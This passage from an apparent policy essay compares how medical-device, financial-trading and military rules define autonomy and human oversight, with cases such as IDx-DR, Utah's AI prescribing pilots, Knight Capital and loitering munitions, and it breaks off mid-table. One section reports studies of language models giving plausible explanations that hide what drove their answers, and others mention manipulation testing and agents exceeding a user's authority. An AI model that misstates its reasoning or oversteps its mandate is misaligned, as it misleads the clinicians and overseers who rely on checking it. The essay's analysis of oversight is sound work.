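The AMA also divides autonomous software into three levels. At the lowest, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a clinician must act to implement them. At the middle level, it starts the process but alerts a clinician, who can override it. At the highest, it starts treatment, and a clinician who disagrees must contest it. This resembles Baum and Laux's distinction between approval and veto. But the appendix classifies work so that doctors and insurers can describe a service, and labeling software "autonomous" in a billing code does not create or remove a duty to supervise it.

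IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical medical equipment, such as surgical robots, and describes autonomy through four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Two insulin pumps might both monitor glucose and calculate a dose but differ in the last function, with one waiting for the patient to confirm the dose and the other delivering it unasked. Describing each function separately shows an engineer where a person is still needed more precisely than a single label would. However, the report is guidance for managing risk and doesn't set a level of autonomy at which a particular oversight duty begins.

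The EU's Medical Device Regulation takes a third approach. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent body normally has to assess products in class IIa or above, and this requirement also affects whether the EU AI Act treats them as high-risk. Autonomy matters more directly under Rule 22, which places certain closed-loop treatment systems in class III because their own diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Rule 11 as part of a wider reform.

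American and European rules can classify the same product very differently. Suppose software gives an oncologist a ranked list of recommended chemotherapy drugs, based on a confirmed diagnosis and published studies, and shows which studies best match the patient. The FDA uses almost exactly this case as an example of software that is not a device. Under Rule 11, the software would be at least class IIa, and arguably class III, because the wrong drug could kill the patient. The results differ because the American classification depends on whether the oncologist can check the list, which Rule 11 does not mention.

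### IDx-DR: a result that no clinician reads

A regulator can ask for strong evidence that a system's results don't need checking, instead of relying on a clinician to check each one. The FDA did this in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a diabetic eye disease that can lead to blindness. Because the system analyses images, its maker could not have used the exemption for clinical decision support in any case.

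*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) describes the main study. The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no earlier experience of retinal imaging took the photographs for the AI system after brief training. A specialist reading centre then judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images, without knowing the system's results. The researchers could compare the system's results with the reading centre's for 819 participants.

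The system correctly identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it (its specificity). Before the trial, the researchers had set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system could produce a result for about 96% of participants. The FDA's announcement gave slightly different figures, 87.4% for sensitivity and 89.5% for specificity.

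Before IDx-DR, a primary care clinic could photograph a patient's retina but needed an eye specialist, on site or elsewhere, to read the picture. The 2018 authorisation allowed the clinic to act on the software's result without anyone interpreting the image. The clinic refers patients who test positive to an eye specialist and retests those who test negative in 12 months.

Under this arrangement, a specialist will probably notice when the system wrongly reports disease, but no one checks for disease it misses. In the trial, it missed about one in eight affected patients. Nobody looks at the picture in these cases, and the patient's next examination is a year away. This may still be an improvement, since a specialist reader would also miss some cases and many patients had never been getting the examination at all. But patients now rely for protection on the trial and on narrow operating limits,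 such as the type of camera and the kind of patient, rather than on a clinician's judgement about each result.

### Utah's pilots: loosening review in stages

IDx-DR went from trial to unsupervised use in a single decision. Utah is trying to reach a similar point with prescriptions by gradually removing the doctor's review. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the profession.

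The first pilot, announced in January 2026, covers prescription renewals by the health technology company Doctronic (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The AI questions the patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The second company, Nolla Health, goes further by using AI to issue first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), its system chooses from approved topical treatments for adults whose acne is not severe. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

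| Stage of review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, with daily reviews |
| A doctor reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

Sources differ slightly on the numbers. The Doctronic figures come from the signed contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug. For Nolla, ASCO AI in Oncology describes a second stage "covering 500 patients", which could mean 500 more after the first 100.

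The doctor's role changes most between the first and second stages, because from the second stage on, the patient may already have taken the medicine by the time the doctor reviews the case. In the third stage, the doctor never sees most cases.

The early stages are also too small to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, and each patient receives one. The chance that at least one such error occurs is about 10% among Nolla's first 100 patients and about 22% among Doctronic's first 250. It reaches about 71% only after all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages. Even then, the reviewing doctor has to recognise the error. Clean results in the first stage are therefore good evidence against common mistakes but weak evidence against rare ones. Missing a rare mistake matters less for acne creams than for the drugs on Doctronic's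 list, which include blood thinners such as apixaban. The Utah Department of Commerce agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the Doctronic pilot pending further discussion. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gave as the main reason that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and added that the company must show consistent safety before moving to the next stage. This was a reasonable answer about the first stage, but the board was concerned that the AI would eventually authorise renewals on its own.

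The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

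One clause in the Doctronic contract comes close to legally recognizing human involvement that is only nominal. The state agrees not to take certain disciplinary action against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the later stages, a renewal may therefore carry the name of a professional who has not considered it. The clause at least protects that professional from some discipline for a decision they did not make, and patients keep their right to sue the company.

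Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Under the four conditions, Nolla probably could not rely on the exemption, because its software analyses photographs of faces and, after the first stage, deals with patients without a professional in between. Doctronic has a slightly better argument while a doctor approves each renewal, because its software can then be described as advising that doctor. It loses that argument once the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy.

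### A convincing rationale that may not be the real one

Suppose a hospital doctor types a breathless patient's symptoms and test results into a general-purpose chatbot and adds, "I'm thinking pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung). The chatbot's reply supports the diagnosis with four clear reasons and a guideline citation. The doctor checks each reason against the chart, finds them all correct and orders treatment.

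Whether the exemption matters here depends first on the chatbot's intended purpose. If its provider does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, it may not be a device, in which case the four conditions do not apply. They do apply if the provider sells a version to hospitals for this purpose. The chatbot might meet the first condition when the doctor types text but fail it when the doctor uploads an X-ray. It would have difficulty meeting the third if patients were also intended users. Because a suspected clot is urgent, the chatbot would normally fail the fourth condition however good its explanation is.

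When the case is not urgent and the doctor has plenty of time, the fourth condition depends on what counts as the "basis" of the recommendation. It could mean the medical evidence that supports the answer, or whatever led the software to give that answer. These are the same for software that applies a published guideline, but they can differ for a language model, because the model generates its explanation as text and nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation behind the answer.

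A model's explanation can read well and still leave out what determined its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two language models multiple-choice questions and introduced a bias, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The models often changed their answers to match, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of 13 tasks. Their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the suggestion and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found a similar problem in newer models that reason at length before answering. When these models used a hint placed in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both studies used test questions and models that are now old, so their percentages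 are a poor guide to how often a current clinical product would leave out such influences.

In the breathless patient's case, the chatbot may have agreed because the doctor had already named the diagnosis. If so, the doctor has mistaken their own first guess, now better argued, for a second opinion. Checking the four reasons would not reveal this, because all four are true. The chatbot's answer omits the evidence for pneumonia, which was not needed to argue for a clot.

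One can reply that the law has never required a faithful account of anyone's thinking. Doctors also reach conclusions by instinct and find reasons afterwards, and a colleague's argument is worth checking even if it isn't what convinced the colleague. If the chart and the guideline support the treatment, the patient should receive it. This reply is persuasive when the evidence is short and complete. For example, if software recommends a lower dose because of a kidney test, the doctor can look up both the result and the dosing table. The reply is weaker when a diagnosis depends on weighing dozens of facts, because an explanation can mislead by leaving some of them out, even if everything it says is true.

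The FDA's guidance does not discuss unfaithful explanations, but two of its points are relevant to them. It wants recommendations to rest on inputs that leave out nothing material, and it considers it helpful for clinicians to understand how the logic was applied to the patient. A regulator could test the second point without looking inside the model. If the chatbot attributes its answer to a blood test, a tester can change the blood test result and see whether the answer changes. The tester can also delete the doctor's own guess and ask again. If the diagnosis then changes, the stated reasons were not its whole basis, and a doctor who reviewed them did not carry out the review that the fourth condition is meant to protect.

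## Trading: whether an algorithm sets the terms of an order

EU financial law gives human review much less weight than American device law, which can exempt medical software because a clinician is able to check its advice. If a computer sets the price, size or timing of an order, the trading usually counts as algorithmic even when a trader approves the order before it reaches the exchange. The firm then has many duties.

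### The EU definition

The EU (2014) defined algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, its main directive on financial markets, as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", "with limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to place the order at all, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. A single parameter is enough, so if a trader chooses the share, the quantity and the highest acceptable price but software picks the moment to buy, the trading is still algorithmic. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses almost the same wording in its glossary entry *algorithmic trading*.

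The directive excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without determining any parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution. The definition therefore does not cover a program that forwards every order unchanged to the Paris exchange, but it does cover a "smart" router that also splits an order for 10,000 shares into twenty pieces and times each one.

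Under Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), human intervention counts as limited or absent if software makes a decision at any one of four stages (initiating, generating, routing or executing an order) according to "pre-determined parameters". A person can therefore be heavily involved at three stages, and the intervention will still count as limited if software makes such a decision at the fourth.

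In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, anticipates that some firms will deny that they trade algorithmically because a trader must authorise each order. ESMA rejects this argument because authorising an order does not change who or what determined its parameters. Trading falls outside the definition only if people determine all the parameters. The briefing is not binding, but it leaves a firm little to gain from adding a confirmation button, which might have been enough to avoid the delivery-robot bylaw. ESMA also observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so the definition covers most of the industry.

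The boundary is less clear when software gives advice. ESMA excludes algorithms that only inform a trader of an investment opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic. If a screen recommends 500 shares at €20 and the trader clicks "send", that is algorithmic trading. If the trader instead types the same figures into a separate order form, the firm can argue that a human determined every parameter, although the trader may have thought no harder about it. ESMA excludes this software because it determines no parameters, which is true of an alert that only names a share but doubtful when the alert also supplies the price and quantity. A supervisor could check how often traders change the suggested figures, and if they almost never do, the typing is only nominal human involvement.

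### When algorithmic trading is also high-frequency

MiFID II has a narrower category for high-frequency trading, which requires: infrastructure built to minimise delay, such as computers housed beside the exchange's own; a system that handles individual orders without human intervention; and a high rate of messages (orders, quotes and cancellations). If a trader genuinely approved each order, the firm would fall outside this category, but its trading would still count as algorithmic.

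Under Article 19 of the European Commission's regulation, a firm's message rate is high if it averages at least two messages per second in any single instrument on a venue, or at least four per second across all instruments there. The count generally includes only liquid instruments and trading with the firm's own money.

On a venue open for eight and a half hours (30,600 seconds), these thresholds come to 61,200 messages a day in one instrument and 122,400 across all instruments. A firm that sends 50,000 messages a day in each of three liquid shares averages about 1.6 per second in each, below the single-instrument threshold. But its total of 150,000 averages 4.9 per second, above the threshold for all instruments, so it has a high message rate.

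Because the test uses an average, it is a poor measure of sudden danger. A firm that sends 10,000 messages in one minute and none for the rest of the day averages only 0.33 per second. The venues' own estimates cover the preceding 12 months, which dilutes a single bad minute even further. However, the main safety duties apply to all algorithmic trading. The high-frequency category adds a duty to keep time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years.

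### What the firm must do

Article 17 of MiFID II, part of the EU's *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, places its duties on an investment firm that "engages in algorithmic trading". Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which begins with *General Organisational Requirements*, sets out those duties in detail.

| Duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test algorithms away from live trading. A designated person authorises each deployment or substantial update. Once a year, test the systems at twice the highest volumes of the past six months. |
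| Pre-trade limits | Automatically block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages. Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it. |
| Real-time monitoring | Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function watch for disorderly trading. Alerts appear within five seconds of an event. |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. |
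| Competent staff | Employ enough people who understand the systems. Risk and compliance staff must have the authority to challenge the traders. |

A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible for all of this.

These rules come close to describing what effective intervention requires. The alerts provide information, the staffing rules cover competence and authority, and the automatic limits gain time by stopping some orders before anyone has to react. But the kill function cancels only orders that have not yet been executed, so the firm still owns any shares the algorithm has already bought.

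The limits also restrain people. ESMA expects firms to have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override on their own, even by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. As in a supervised car, people are there to catch the machine's mistakes, but trading software also has to stop people from approving a mistaken order.

### American rules: duties at the point of access

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a different approach in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Access to an exchange or a similar trading system triggers the duty, which falls on the broker or dealer that has this access or provides it to someone else, whether the orders come from an algorithm or a person.

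*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades. The controls must remain under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some that another registered broker can apply better. A customer therefore cannot loosen them. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule does not define autonomy, and a broker cannot avoid it by arguing about how much a human contributed to an order.

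The EU also has an access duty, but it applies to a smaller group. If a firm gives clients "direct electronic access", which lets them send orders to a venue under the firm's trading code, the firm must run those orders through its own controls and ensure the clients comply with the rules.

Some US rules apply specifically to algorithms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, requires their staff to register if they design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies, under a rule listed in its *Market Access Rule*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, once wanted to go much further. Its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, proposed risk controls specifically for automated trading. National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes Algorithmic Trading Regulations* explains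 that the definition covered more than high-frequency trading but excluded orders that a person entered manually if no computer had any further discretion over them. It probably would not have covered a trader who retyped a machine's recommendation. The proposals would also have made some automated traders register and let the CFTC see source code without a subpoena.

The commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposals in June 2020, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) from FIA, a futures industry association. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC said commenters had called the rules overly prescriptive, redundant and too costly. The agency also doubted its original assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading.

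If that assumption is wrong, there is less reason to define automated trading at all. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) instead require exchanges to have rules against market disruptions, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and notify the agency of significant disruptions. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020) supported the rule as an incremental step whose limited requirements reach traders only indirectly. The drawback is that traders' obligations depend on what each exchange requires.

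### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

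In July 2012 Knight installed new code for SMARS, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, without retesting the function. When flagged orders reached the missed server on 1 August 2012, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect that the parent orders had been filled.

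Within 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion too much of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion too much of the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

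The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the point where orders left SMARS, had not linked its capital limits to an automatic stop, and gave staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The chief executive's annual certification was also defective because it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

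Power Peg followed fixed instructions and learned nothing, so it was not autonomous under any strict definition. The Defense Science Board would have called it automated. A law that required oversight only for systems that adapt or choose among courses of action would not have applied to one of the most expensive software failures in trading history. The EU definition would have covered SMARS, because SMARS divided up orders as well as routing them. The market access rule applied without anyone having to classify the software.

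The market access rule had already applied to Knight for a year, but it did not prevent the failure. Putting the duty on the right firm achieves little if the firm does not build the controls. Closer human monitoring could not have replaced those controls. Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, almost 1,500 per second, so an alert that met the EU's five-second deadline could have arrived after more than 7,000 trades. Knight needed an automatic limit to act first. A person with clear instructions and the authority to disconnect SMARS could still have saved Knight most of the money, because disconnecting it would have taken only a minute or two.

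### An agent that trades for a retail customer

A saver in Lyon connects an AI agent built on a language model to her brokerage account and asks it to invest €200 a week in European shares. The agent reads the news, picks the shares, sets the prices and submits the orders through the broker's ordinary app. She checks the account once a month.

This easily meets the EU definition, since the agent determines almost every parameter and nobody reviews the orders. Identifying who bears the duty is much harder. Article 17 applies to investment firms, and the saver is not one. The agent's provider may be one if it manages her portfolio at its own discretion under a mandate, which is a regulated service. If the provider sells a general-purpose assistant that she chose to connect to her account, the case for treating it as an investment firm is weaker.

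That leaves the broker, which probably does not provide direct electronic access. The European Commission's regulation excludes arrangements in which the client cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market, and an ordinary retail app does not offer that control. The broker might still be engaged in algorithmic trading under ESMA's 2026 briefing, which applies that label to a firm executing an order if another "market participant" operates the algorithm that initiates it. But ESMA's example involves two firms, and *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear how this would work in practice. If the principle does not extend to a saver with an agent, nobody owes the specific duties for that algorithmic trading, although the broker would still need some protection against erroneous orders under its general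 organisational duties.

In the United States, the same customer's broker would have to apply the market access rule to every order it sends to an exchange. The rule would apply whether the customer, the agent or both had chosen the shares, and whether or not the broker knew that an agent was involved.

But these controls mainly protect the broker and the market. If the customer tells the agent to sell half her shares and it sells all of them, the order may be a normal size at a normal price. No control will stop it then, because the broker never saw her instruction and can't compare the order with it.

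FINRA warns that AI agents, a new focus of its annual report, may act without human validation and exceed the user's actual or intended authority (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as expecting at least some human oversight, or modified quality testing, when firms use generative AI. But FINRA supervises brokers, so its warnings have more force for an agent that a broker runs than for one that a customer connects. FINRA also presents its suggestions on agents as things that firms "may want to consider", rather than as new rules.

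### An agent that chooses its own strategy

A trading firm gives an agent €10 million and tells it to make a profit on European government bonds without losing more than €500,000. The agent starts the morning by trading on price differences between two countries' bonds. At eleven it switches to trading futures based on a central banker's speech, though nobody at the firm has told it to use either strategy.

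The phrase "pre-determined parameters" in Article 18 may not cover AI agents. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes these agents as able to act "without predefined rules or logic programming". If that is right, the firm could argue that Article 18 does not apply to its agent. That would be perverse, because a simple program that buys whenever a price falls by 2% would be subject to the rules while a system with far more freedom would not.

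There are good answers to this argument. The loss limit and the objective are parameters that the firm set in advance, and the numerical weights of the agent's model arguably are too. Article 18 also only adds detail to the directive's broader definition, and an agent that trades all day without consulting anyone plainly operates with "limited or no human intervention". ESMA's briefing supports a broad reading, since its examples of algorithmic trading include strategies driven by machine learning. A court would probably adopt that reading, but the wording still leaves room for the firm's argument. Lawmakers could remove it by deleting the words "according to pre-determined parameters".

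Even if the definition covers the agent, the duties that follow are hard to apply. The firm must test each strategy before deployment, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", and counts new decision rules or new instruments as possible reasons to retest. On that view, the agent's switch at eleven o'clock may be a new strategy, which would have needed testing and authorisation first. The firm might reply that "make a profit on government bonds" is one strategy that includes both approaches. ESMA warns against combining too much in one strategy, because nobody can then test it properly or trace bad trading back to it. A practical solution would be to let the agent switch only among strategies that the firm has already tested.

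According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, some firms are already looking at agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders with varying levels of human oversight. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor its detailed rules on algorithmic trading specifically address AI, but it expects supervisors to examine how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessments. It also notes that the EU AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

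ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. According to Debevoise, FINRA's report describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs when monitoring generative AI. An investigator could use such logs to see which instructions the agent received and what it did. The logs would be less reliable evidence of why it acted, because a language model's stated reason for selling a bond may leave out what led to the sale.

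The market access rule avoids the argument over parameters, because a broker can reject an order for €50 million whatever strategy produced it. Lawmakers could place similar duties on whoever gives an AI agent access to other systems, such as a bank account or a mailbox. But an access control works best when a bad action looks different from a good one. It can catch an order with three extra zeros more easily than a foolish investment of someone's savings, which looks like any other order.

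## Weapons: selecting and engaging a target without human intervention

Rules on autonomous weapons generally do not classify a weapon as autonomous if a person has to approve each target. The strictest duties then do not apply, even if that person knows very little about the target. Under EU trading rules, by contrast, a trader's approval of an order does not change how the law classifies the order.

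Human oversight duties for autonomous weapons have a weaker legal basis than those for cars, medical software or trading. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so the main texts are an internal directive of the US Department of Defense and an unfinished UN draft. The general law of war, or international humanitarian law, still applies to every attack. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions.

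### The American definition

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

A weapon can meet this definition even while someone is watching it. The directive calls the weapon "operator-supervised" if it is designed to let an operator stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A common example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships. In automatic mode, it detects and tracks an incoming missile, then fires unless a sailor intervenes.

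A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided the operator still decides what to attack. The category includes some missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's seeker turns on.

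The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what the military intends it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The Altius could therefore meet both definitions.

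The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. Under the directive, the term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

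### The review that follows

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before fielding.

Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the attack or prompt the operator for more input. Before fielding, the officials check test results and training. They also check that operators can readily understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

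Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, to objects.

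A Phalanx that protects a crewed ship from missiles is exempt from the review, but the navy would need it to use the same gun to select people in small boats as targets.

The FDA treats urgency as a reason to regulate medical software, because a doctor has no time to check its advice, whereas in the directive it is part of the reason for an exemption. The exemption makes sense for a ship under missile attack, since waiting for approval could kill the crew. But it depends on the target being an object, and an operator may have only seconds to notice that a supposed missile is a friendly aircraft.

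The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities fall outside the directive, so an AI agent that chose an enemy computer network and disabled it would not need this review, whatever damage it did. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) cites a Pentagon official as saying that other policies already governed cyber systems.

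### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying it in the 2023 revision. According to Breaking Defense, that revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Just Security reports that the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately chosen flexible wording because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

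A commander may exercise sound judgement without keeping control of a weapon, for example by sending it for ten minutes into a stretch of sea known to be empty of civilian ships, with no means of recalling it. Many governments want more than judgement alone. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British policy uses "appropriate human oversight" but also endorses meaningful human control. None of these phrases is specific enough for an engineer to use as a design requirement.

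The American wording may have changed in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, so anyone applying the definitions above, which date from January 2023, should check for a later text. (The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the department now also uses the name Department of War.)

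The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, so a supplier that sees its product misbehaving would have to persuade the military to stop it. The directive may soon apply to many more weapons, since the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

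### The UN draft, word by word

Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) maintains a draft called the *Rolling text* (2025). The version of 18 December 2025 records wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus, with the caveat that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

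The draft describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The components need not be in the same physical unit. If software in a command centre chose targets and sent them to drones that fired without human approval, the software and drones together could qualify.

The system must also be one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". All three are required, so a machine that finds and chooses a target but leaves the firing to a person is outside the description. The American definition lists only selecting and engaging, but it defines selecting as a form of identifying, so the practical difference is probably small. The word "can" may matter more, because read literally it covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if its operators never switch that mode on.

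The system must do all this without intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks", so human involvement counts only during the tasks. An officer can launch the weapon without taking it outside the description, because the launch comes before the weapon identifies anything. If an officer must confirm the target before the weapon fires, the weapon falls outside the description, because the confirmation happens during the tasks. A supervisor who could stop the weapon but does nothing has not intervened. The American directive states this explicitly, while the UN draft only implies it.

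The draft sets no minimum standard for human intervention, so an operator who confirms forty targets in a minute seems to count as intervening just as much as one who studies a single target for an hour. ESMA closed a similar gap in trading by asking who determined the terms of the order.

Clause A, one of three that follow the description, provides that a system is not excluded just because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Otherwise a government could argue that its weapon was not autonomous because an officer had specified which radar signals it should detect, and that argument would exclude almost every weapon. But the clause does not settle how precise the parameters can be before the human has in effect selected the target. "Tanks" is clearly a parameter and the coordinates of one parked tank are clearly a selection, but "the three tanks that crossed the bridge at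 noon" could be either.

A system still fits the description under clause B even if someone uses it only to destroy objects or injure people, so the word "lethal" does little to narrow the description. Clause C leaves room to change the description or exclude certain types of system later. A navy worried about its ship defences might rely on clause C.

### One munition, six definitions

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, is a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving into a target. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it searches for radar signals and attacks the source without a human approving the target.

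*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) identifies 12 official definitions from states and international organisations. China's 2018 definition presents five minimum characteristics, all of which a weapon must have to meet it: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2016 France required a total absence of human supervision, with no communication or control link to the chain of command, and added that no such weapons existed.

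Under British military doctrine from 2017, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", roughly as a junior officer understands the purpose of an order. The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition requires only that a weapon select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

| Definition | Is the Harpy autonomous? |
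|---|---|
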